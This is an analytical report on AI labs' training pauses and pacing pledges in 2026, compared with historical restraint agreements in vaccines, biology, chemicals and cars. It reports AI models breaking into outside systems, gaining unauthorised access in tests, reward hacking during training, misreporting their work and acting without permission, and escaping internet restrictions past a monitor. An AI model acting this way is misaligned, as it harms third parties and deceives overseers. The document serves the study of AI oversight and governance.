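Anthropic held back its first Claude for safety research in 2022 and released it in March 2023. By then, ChatGPT had had the market largely to itself for more than three months. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back no longer kept chatbots from the public, so most of the reason for waiting was gone. The delay may have slowed the whole industry by a few months, but Anthropic lost the lead by waiting.

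Anthropic's next delay is the best example of a lab keeping a pause pledge under commercial pressure. In February 2025, members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for testing, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg reporting. If the model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to add safeguards, weaken the model or postpone the launch. After almost a week, the team concluded the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it.

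Amodei called the decision painful, although the delay lasted only a few days. The episode shows that a written threshold can make a company stop and check, but not what Anthropic would have done if the tests had shown that the model crossed the threshold and the safeguards had needed three more months.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations because it was so good at hacking. Engineers with no security training could ask it to look for serious flaws overnight and have a working exploit by morning, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic's written policy probably didn't require the restriction. The policy's main thresholds concerned weapons and automated research, and Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as very low in its risk report.

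Altman first dismissed the restricted release as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI then announced that it would offer its own GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders" (Machine Herald, 2026, citing TechCrunch). This is a fairly good example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a lab's safety practices because staff and customers want them. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic.

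But OpenAI gave up little revenue by copying the restriction. It still sold the general-purpose GPT-5.5 to everyone, and security companies are good customers for a specialised model. An unauthorised group also reportedly got access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restriction. Ordinary customers waited only about two months before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the less restricted version for approved partners, and still did so with Mythos 5.1 in September, ITPro reported.

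Fable 5 was on sale only briefly before the US government had it pulled in June, as the blogger Vonk (2026) recalls in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Anthropic relaunched it in early July. OpenAI couldn't take full advantage of the gap because officials were also holding up GPT-5.6. Of all the delays in 2026, this came closest to a common rule, since it held up both leading labs and neither seems to have gained much of a lead from it. But officials imposed it, so it is little evidence of whether either lab would have waited voluntarily.

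### OpenAI's training halt

After its agents broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

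On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its written Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios, Altman had said in July that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, so the threshold prolonged and widened restraint that was already under way.

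OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. Because OpenAI announced both findings together, it never officially reached the point at which its framework calls for a halt. That is how the policy should work if the safeguards were ready, but OpenAI assessed both the danger and the safeguards itself.

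OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. In a simulation based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. However, AISI found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack software suppliers without authorisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra's improvement on the behaviour OpenAI was looking for doesn't guarantee that it was safer in general.

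The halt ended on 3 September, when OpenAI launched Astra. The company first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, but planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Safety testing had slowed the release, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much without knowing the original launch date.

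The slowdown wasn't industry-wide, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 three days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out.

OpenAI's restraint slowed it down when it was already behind, and the company estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. These figures come from 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai. But Altman said that new models were still due soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so OpenAI was giving up future progress more than current sales.

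Some commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Marketing alone seems an unlikely explanation, given how much OpenAI changed in its research systems after a serious and embarrassing incident. But the commenters were right that outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a disappointing training run.

### Anthropic's less visible pauses

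Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. (An environment here is a set of tasks, with software that scores the model's attempts.) Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's two-week pause, which was also partial.

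The same post described how Anthropic had held back earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to get good scores without doing the tasks properly. In April, it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty, and reinstated those only after repairing them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

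No written threshold triggered any of this. Anthropic mostly describes it as fixing problems that made its models behave worse. A company would have good reason to fix such problems even without rivals or a safety policy, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product.

In game-theory models, restraint spreads when each side can see the other slowing down. Anthropic didn't disclose its April freeze until August, so rivals couldn't have responded to it before then. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training within a few weeks of each other, each soon after an incident of its own. Those incidents are enough to explain the pauses, though the timing also fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

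A lab may also keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to restraint. In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that it didn't plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work, and Anthropic told reporters that it routinely trained such exploratory models. Model 2 was speeding up Anthropic's research even without a release.

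### The calls for pacing

In June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI called for a way to slow the whole industry. Anthropic wanted a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that the OpenAI post containing that proposal also listed building an automated AI researcher as a core goal.

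In late July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. According to the text Clark reproduced, the signatories wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to help create that option. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

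Some people in the industry credited the statement with the summer's training pauses. Nolan reported that Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the statement. But OpenAI had already paused some training before the statement, because of the break-in, which counts against this explanation at least in OpenAI's case. The statement may still have made it easier for OpenAI to keep its largest run on hold into late August.

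Pachocki went further on 6 September, three days after Astra's release, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, he added that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but he thought broader measures were necessary.

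This was a striking statement from OpenAI's chief scientist, but "for much longer" and "as needed" leave the timing open. On the same day, OpenAI reported in another post that its researchers were now getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July break-in, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

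Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
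3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is meant to make a later limit verifiable but doesn't itself slow anyone down. The second and third steps could slow the labs, but they depend on rivals and governments.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed the call but expected research to continue at about the same speed, with companies perhaps withholding new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be weaker restraint than Amodei proposed, because a lab could keep using its best models to build better ones, as Anthropic was doing with Model 2. Hassabis had said in January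 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined.

### The White House Accord

President Trump wanted the companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term he had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

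- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no speed limit, capability threshold or penalty.

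Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products the same day. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. That could ease the pressure from public investors, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private ones.

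Amodei's third step also made a little progress. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn of the other's accidents, but the agreement doesn't commit either to slow down.

### What the labs released and what they withheld

In the 67 days between Amodei's essay and 18 November, American labs released at least a dozen models, including new flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many were cheaper versions of existing models, but customers saw no general slowdown.

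On 28 September OpenAI scrapped an important release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided. But it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it didn't meet the company's standard for safety and alignment, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

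No capability threshold required the cancellation, since OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often launched products. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 75 days after the previous one, compared with 56 days between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google and Anthropic both released strong models in the meantime. The cancellation probably did more commercial harm to the lab that made it than any other decision in this period.

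Even so, a careful company might have cancelled the model for commercial reasons alone, because businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers would love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

OpenAI had also stopped some training again. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said its staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this was a top-priority alert, staff seem to have been slow to act. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models. The training was still paused when it cancelled GPT-6.1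 Astra, a separate model.

### The steps announced in November

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is the clearest case of a lab delaying a particular training run to pace development. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to have announced anything similar.

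The six-week delay is short compared with the extra time Amodei says safety research needs. Anthropic would need eight or nine such delays to gain a year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks of a year at that speed, Anthropic would still make about 77% more progress than in a full year at the old pace (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77). In practice it would make more, because its staff can keep improving existing models while they wait.

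Amodei listed other voluntary steps. Anthropic had paused some launches and brought in embedded evaluators, and after training each model that "advances the frontier", it would try waiting 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

The wait is a mild rule about speed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 69 days apart. If each model were essential for building the next, and research stopped during the wait, the cycle would grow from 69 to 83 days and progress would slow by about 17%. But researchers can keep using the previous model, so the real effect should be much smaller.

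OpenAI's equivalents were stronger monitoring, a promise of embedded evaluators, and an offer to measure progress openly. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to pass a common capability limit until they could monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that no agreement or rule backed the proposal.

One measure he suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text. OpenAI published the logarithm of this figure for its models, measured on a fixed sample of internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4. It would be about 50% in the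 range Pachocki gives.

An agreed measure would make pacing much less vague, but a limit based on perplexity could miss a lot of progress. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The models improved enormously through later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. Publishing the scores still put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because they showed competitors how far it had got.

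### Did the calls for pacing change anything?

A sceptic would say that the calls changed nothing that would lose a lab customers. The labs kept launching flagships, the accord has no penalties, and Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after releasing a new top model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, so investors evidently didn't panic, but one day's trading in a company that had listed on 19 November is weak evidence of what they thought about it. Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look the most serious about safety while trying not to slow so much that customers left.

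A more hopeful view is that labs can't agree to slow down until someone can check that they are doing so, which first requires embedded evaluators and shared measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

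The sceptic seems mostly right about 2026 so far. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was the most expensive act of restraint, but it followed bad test results and might well have happened even if nobody had called for pacing. The hopeful view also depends on evaluators getting the access they were promised, and Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far given them less. But the sceptic can't easily explain why Anthropic postponed a training run when no incident, test result or written rule required it. A better test will come in January, particularly if a rival has just released something stronger and Anthropic's safety work isn't finished.

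## Which restraint agreements in other fields held, and why?

Competitors in other fields have sometimes kept a promise to hold back, but usually a regulator, a funder or a treaty backed the promise. The closest parallel to a pause pledge is the one that nine vaccine makers signed in September 2020 while racing one another. They kept it, although the US drug regulator did more than the pledge to make them wait. Biologists who stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 relied much more on one another's word, but their pause lasted only seven months.

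### Nine vaccine makers in a race

President Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. At the end of August, Stephen Hahn, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), raised the possibility of emergency approval before the end of Phase 3, the large human trials that show whether a vaccine works. The developer would have to request it, according to *US floats idea of early approval for eventual vaccine* (Medical Xpress, 2020). The Financial Times had also reported that the administration might fast-track AstraZeneca's vaccine, though the company said it had held no talks about doing so, according to *AstraZeneca denies it is in discussions to fast-track U.S. approval* (Kahn, 2020). A company that applied early could hope for the first sales and the administration's goodwill.

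On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi pledged to apply for approval or emergency use of their COVID-19 vaccines only after showing safety and efficacy in a Phase 3 trial that meets the requirements of regulators such as the FDA (Pfizer, *Biopharma Leaders Unite To Stand With Science*, 2020). The pledge has no competitor clause and no penalty for breaking it.

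Most of the signatories gave up little by signing. Only three companies had begun a Phase 3 trial in the US by then, according to a 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The others were still some way from the threshold, as the AI labs were when they wrote their first policies. But Pfizer and its partner BioNTech hoped for a first result by the end of October.

The pledge also didn't state how many infections a trial had to record, or how long a company had to watch volunteers for side effects, before the company could call its vaccine safe and effective.

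### What Pfizer did about its early analysis

Pfizer gave half its volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waited for people to catch COVID-19. It planned a final analysis at 164 cases, with an outside committee checking the results earlier, at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases. Luck matters more when there are few cases, so the earlier checks required higher efficacy, the percentage by which the vaccine reduces cases. The threshold was 76.9% at 32 cases but only 52.3% at 164, according to the journal Science.

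At 32 cases, that bar allows at most 6 cases in the vaccinated group, against 26 in the placebo group (1 − 6/26 = 76.9%). If a vaccine's true efficacy is E, the probability that a new case is in the vaccinated group is (1 − E)/(2 − E). For a vaccine at the FDA's minimum of 50%, that is one in three, and the chance of 6 or fewer vaccinated cases out of 32 is about 5%. At 70% efficacy, the chance of meeting the bar is still only 37%. The early look was therefore more likely to miss a good vaccine than to pass a poor one. Its main weakness was that it would come before the company knew much about side effects.

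The FDA strongly recommended waiting for more cases. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned a first analysis at 32 cases because they expected infections to build up slowly, but by mid-October daily cases in the trial were rising from one or two to ten or more. The 62nd case would clearly follow soon after the 32nd, so the companies asked to drop that analysis.

Pfizer would have had to carry out and report the analysis if it confirmed a 32nd case before the FDA agreed to drop that requirement. To avoid this, it stored nasal swabs from volunteers with symptoms without testing them. The FDA approved the change on 3 November, election day. Stored and new swabs together brought the total to 94 cases, which the committee reviewed on 8 November. Pfizer announced efficacy of more than 90% the next day.

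A company can evidently control when it crosses a threshold by choosing when to test. In this case the delay held back good news, but an AI lab that put off a test for dangerous abilities would be holding back bad news. The lab could truthfully keep saying that no test had put its model over the threshold.

Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of hiding the result until after the vote, which the companies denied. The accusation resurfaced when the House Judiciary Committee (2025) subpoenaed Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer vaccine scientist. GSK, where he later worked, had told the committee that he described a decision, involving Pfizer's three most senior researchers, to slow the trial deliberately. CNN reported that Dormitzer disputed this and said the team had sought authorisation as early as it could. The committee heard the claim second-hand, and the surge in infections is enough to explain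 the change of plan. Even if the claim were true, Pfizer would have moved more slowly than its pledge required.

### The regulator's part

Over the summer, the FDA had told manufacturers informally that it wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose. In September it sent formal guidance to the White House for approval. Officials there objected because the rule would push any authorisation past the election, and they blocked the guidance for weeks.

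On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. Trump's chief of staff called Hahn later that day to approve the formal guidance. This account comes from the Select Subcommittee, which Democrats controlled, but it rests largely on internal messages and an interview with Hahn, whom Trump had appointed.

Ten days later, Bourla wrote in *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* that Pfizer might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked, but wouldn't have enough safety data until the third week of November. Pfizer applied on 20 November. The FDA's advisers discussed the application in public on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day.

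The companies held back mainly because of the two-month rule. Under the pledge alone, Pfizer could have applied about three weeks earlier on a good 32-case result and argued that it had kept its word. The rule also bound Moderna, its closest rival, which had said it couldn't apply before 25 November, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Pfizer could therefore wait without losing its lead.

But the pledge probably helped the FDA hold out. The agency can't authorise a vaccine that nobody submits, so a White House that wanted one before the election needed a willing company as well as a compliant regulator. When officials were blocking the guidance, the leading Western developers had already promised publicly not to apply early.

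The vaccine makers would have found it almost impossible to hide a broken promise, because the FDA sees the trial data and its advisers discuss them openly. An AI lab, by contrast, can train a model past a threshold and use it internally without applying to anyone for permission. The vaccine makers also had little to fear from rivals outside the pledge. China had approved three late-stage candidates for emergency use by September, BGR reported, but their makers couldn't sell them in the US without the FDA's permission.

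### The biologists' moratorium

The 1974 moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, began with one scientist holding back alone. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed that part of the work after another biologist objected (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

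A new enzyme soon made it much easier to join DNA. Other scientists began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria, and some wanted to do the kind of experiment Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg's restraint would only have left the experiment to someone else.

On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The pause would last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and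 that the pause would hold up worthwhile research.

The laboratories asked to pause some recombinant DNA experiments were competing to publish first. The eleven scientists who signed the letter calling for the moratorium included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered one of the main techniques and had as much to lose by stopping as anyone. The letter set no penalty, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite many protests.

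It is hard to prove that no one broke the pause. Fredrickson points out that scientists usually reveal their discoveries, because they get credit only for evidence that others can check. Publishing during the pause would have exposed a violator, but someone could have done the work quietly and published afterwards. Still, the field was small, and its members met often and depended on one another for materials, so a secret would have been hard to keep.

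The moratorium also required fairly little sacrifice, because it covered only two kinds of experiment and laboratories could continue most of their work. The letter called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave everyone a rough date for reconsidering the moratorium.

About 150 scientists attended that meeting, at Asilomar in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. By then the agreement was under strain. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts and government agencies might intervene, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with appropriate safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed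 the final statement.

The safeguards lasted because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, adopted them. A day after the Asilomar meeting, it made the meeting's statement the interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976 it issued formal guidelines that bound its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). A biologist who ignored them now risked losing a grant as well as the respect of colleagues.

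So the pledge alone restrained researchers for seven months, and then the NIH took over. Fredrickson isn't a neutral historian, because he issued the 1976 guidelines as the agency's director, but the dates support this account. The voluntary period also came before most of the commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Boyer didn't co-found Genentech until 1976.

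Recombinant DNA research turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared. In 1977 scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and the Asilomar restrictions eased substantially at the end of 1978. The 1974 pause may still have been sensible given what people knew at the time. But it stopped the experiments most likely to show how dangerous the research was, and a pause in AI training could have the same drawback.

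### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, competed with companies such as Allied Chemical and Britain's ICI. DuPont promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement in June 1975 to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard through its effect on ozone.

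DuPont had pledged to stop selling CFCs if the evidence against them was good enough, but it decided for itself whether the evidence met that standard. Nobody could therefore prove that it was breaking its pledge, even though anyone could see that it was still selling CFCs. If it had stopped alone, its customers could have bought the same gases elsewhere.

The US banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1980 DuPont helped set up an industry group that lobbied against further limits. Around the same time, DuPont wound down most of its research on substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and had little market without regulation.

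British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the century, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join. A producer that cut back therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a foreign rival, and the limits created a market for substitutes.

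Even then, DuPont didn't accept that the evidence met its condition. Early in 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, saying the science didn't call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Nine days later DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs completely.

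The promise deserves some credit for this. DuPont went further than the treaty, which then required only a 50% cut, and acted soon after getting the kind of evidence it had said it was waiting for. But it had kept producing CFCs for nearly 13 years, and gave them up only once a common rule limited its rivals too. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. The treaty and the new evidence seem to have mattered much more than the advertisement.

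### Japan's 280-horsepower cap

From 1989, Japanese car makers limited the stated power of the cars they sold in Japan to 280 metric horsepower (about 206 kilowatts). No law set this limit. Road deaths had passed 10,000 a year in 1988, and the transport ministry, which approved new models for sale, was pressing the industry to stop competing on engine power. The companies, including Nissan, Toyota, Honda and Mitsubishi, settled on roughly the output of the most powerful cars they were then launching, so they could comply without weakening any car already on sale.

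The carmakers had an obvious incentive to advertise more horsepower, because a higher figure helps sell a sports car and foreign manufacturers hadn't joined the agreement. Toyota sold its 1990s Supra with about 320 horsepower in the US but rated the Japanese version at 280.

Rivals would have spotted a higher number in a brochure immediately, but an engine's actual output was harder to establish. Magazines and tuning shops usually measured power at the wheels and then estimated how much the gearbox and axles had absorbed. If a car delivered 260 horsepower at the wheels, its engine was producing about 289 with losses of 10%, or 325 with losses of 20%. Nissan rated its last Skyline GT-R, which went on sale in 1999, at 280 horsepower, but even with that uncertainty, testers commonly put it well above 300.

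The manufacturers' association dropped the cap in July 2004, arguing that engine power had no clear link to road deaths, which had fallen below 8,000 a year. Honda launched a 300-horsepower Legend that October.

The ministry never made the cap a formal rule, so the only visible restraint was the companies' own agreement, though none of them wanted a quarrel with the officials who approved their cars. The cap probably lasted 15 years because it limited the power that companies stated more than the power their engines produced. A capability limit for AI labs could last just as long if each lab measured its own models, because every lab could report a score below the limit while its models kept improving.

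## Which restraint agreements collapsed, and how did they fail?

Three restraint agreements collapsed in different ways. American car makers secretly cheated on their 1957 promise to stay out of racing until one of them openly quit. A single distiller ended a 48-year ban on television advertising by breaking it in public, and nobody stopped it. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to end a pause in nuclear testing, then announced that it was resuming. No outside authority could punish a member of any of these agreements for breaking its word.

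### The car makers' racing ban

American car makers in the mid-1950s used racing victories to sell ordinary cars. After a crash at Le Mans killed 84 people in 1955, the public grew more worried about fast cars, and members of Congress talked of restricting them. In February 1957 the president of General Motors (GM) suggested that the industry play down performance before the government stepped in, according to PontiacV8's *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963*, an enthusiast's history that reproduces period press clippings.

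The Automobile Manufacturers Association agreed unanimously on 6 June 1957 that its members would stop advertising speed, withdraw from stock-car races and no longer supply the pace car for the Indianapolis 500. Time reported that the companies were also tired of the expense, so each stood to save money as long as its rivals stayed out too.

The resolution left private teams free to race, so a manufacturer could quietly support one. Sports Illustrated's *Scorecard* (1962) named an unofficial team or partner for Ford, Pontiac, Chevrolet and Plymouth. Companies also listed racing parts as "optional equipment", which anyone could order but mostly racing drivers wanted. In April 1961 Ford bought Autolite, a spark plug maker with a $2 million racing programme, and reasoned that the agreement didn't cover a supplier. Two months later Henry Ford II, Ford's chairman, became president of the association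 that had adopted the ban.

Ford's managers believed that GM's Pontiac division was getting secret factory help. Pontiac won 22 races in the main stock-car series in 1962, to Ford's six (*Ford's Big Plunge into Racing*, Sports Illustrated, 1962). Lee Iacocca, who ran the Ford division, said Ford's sales rose in an area after one of its cars won there. In June 1962 Henry Ford II pulled the company out of the agreement, admitting that some car divisions, "including our own", had interpreted it more and more freely (*NASCAR In 1962*, SPEED SPORT, 2023). Chrysler left immediately after.

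GM stayed in the agreement, at least formally. In January 1963 it ordered its divisions to stop their racing programmes, and a Pontiac engineer later recalled that anyone who disobeyed would be fired. The reason for the order isn't certain, but GM was already worried that the government would act against it for dominating the car market. If that was why it gave the order, fear of the government restrained GM more than its promise had.

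American Motors, a smaller company, kept the agreement throughout. It is unclear how much this hurt the company. Jalopnik's *How The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight* says American Motors' sales were falling because its cars never appeared at the track, while PontiacV8 describes 1963 as a banner year for the company.

The agreement failed mainly because its members could still compete through third parties. A pause pledge would have the same loophole if it covered a lab's own training runs but not those of its partners or subsidiaries.

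### The distillers' broadcasting ban

American distillers voluntarily stopped advertising on radio in 1936 and extended the ban to television in 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and the distillers, who were politically vulnerable, offered the radio ban as a goodwill gesture, according to their trade body's spokeswoman in the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and made no such promise.

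This ban was very clear, and a distiller could only break it in public, where its rivals were almost certain to notice. But by 1996 sales of spirits had been falling for 15 years, while beer and wine companies could still advertise on television.

Seagram, which made Crown Royal whisky, tested the ban in small steps:

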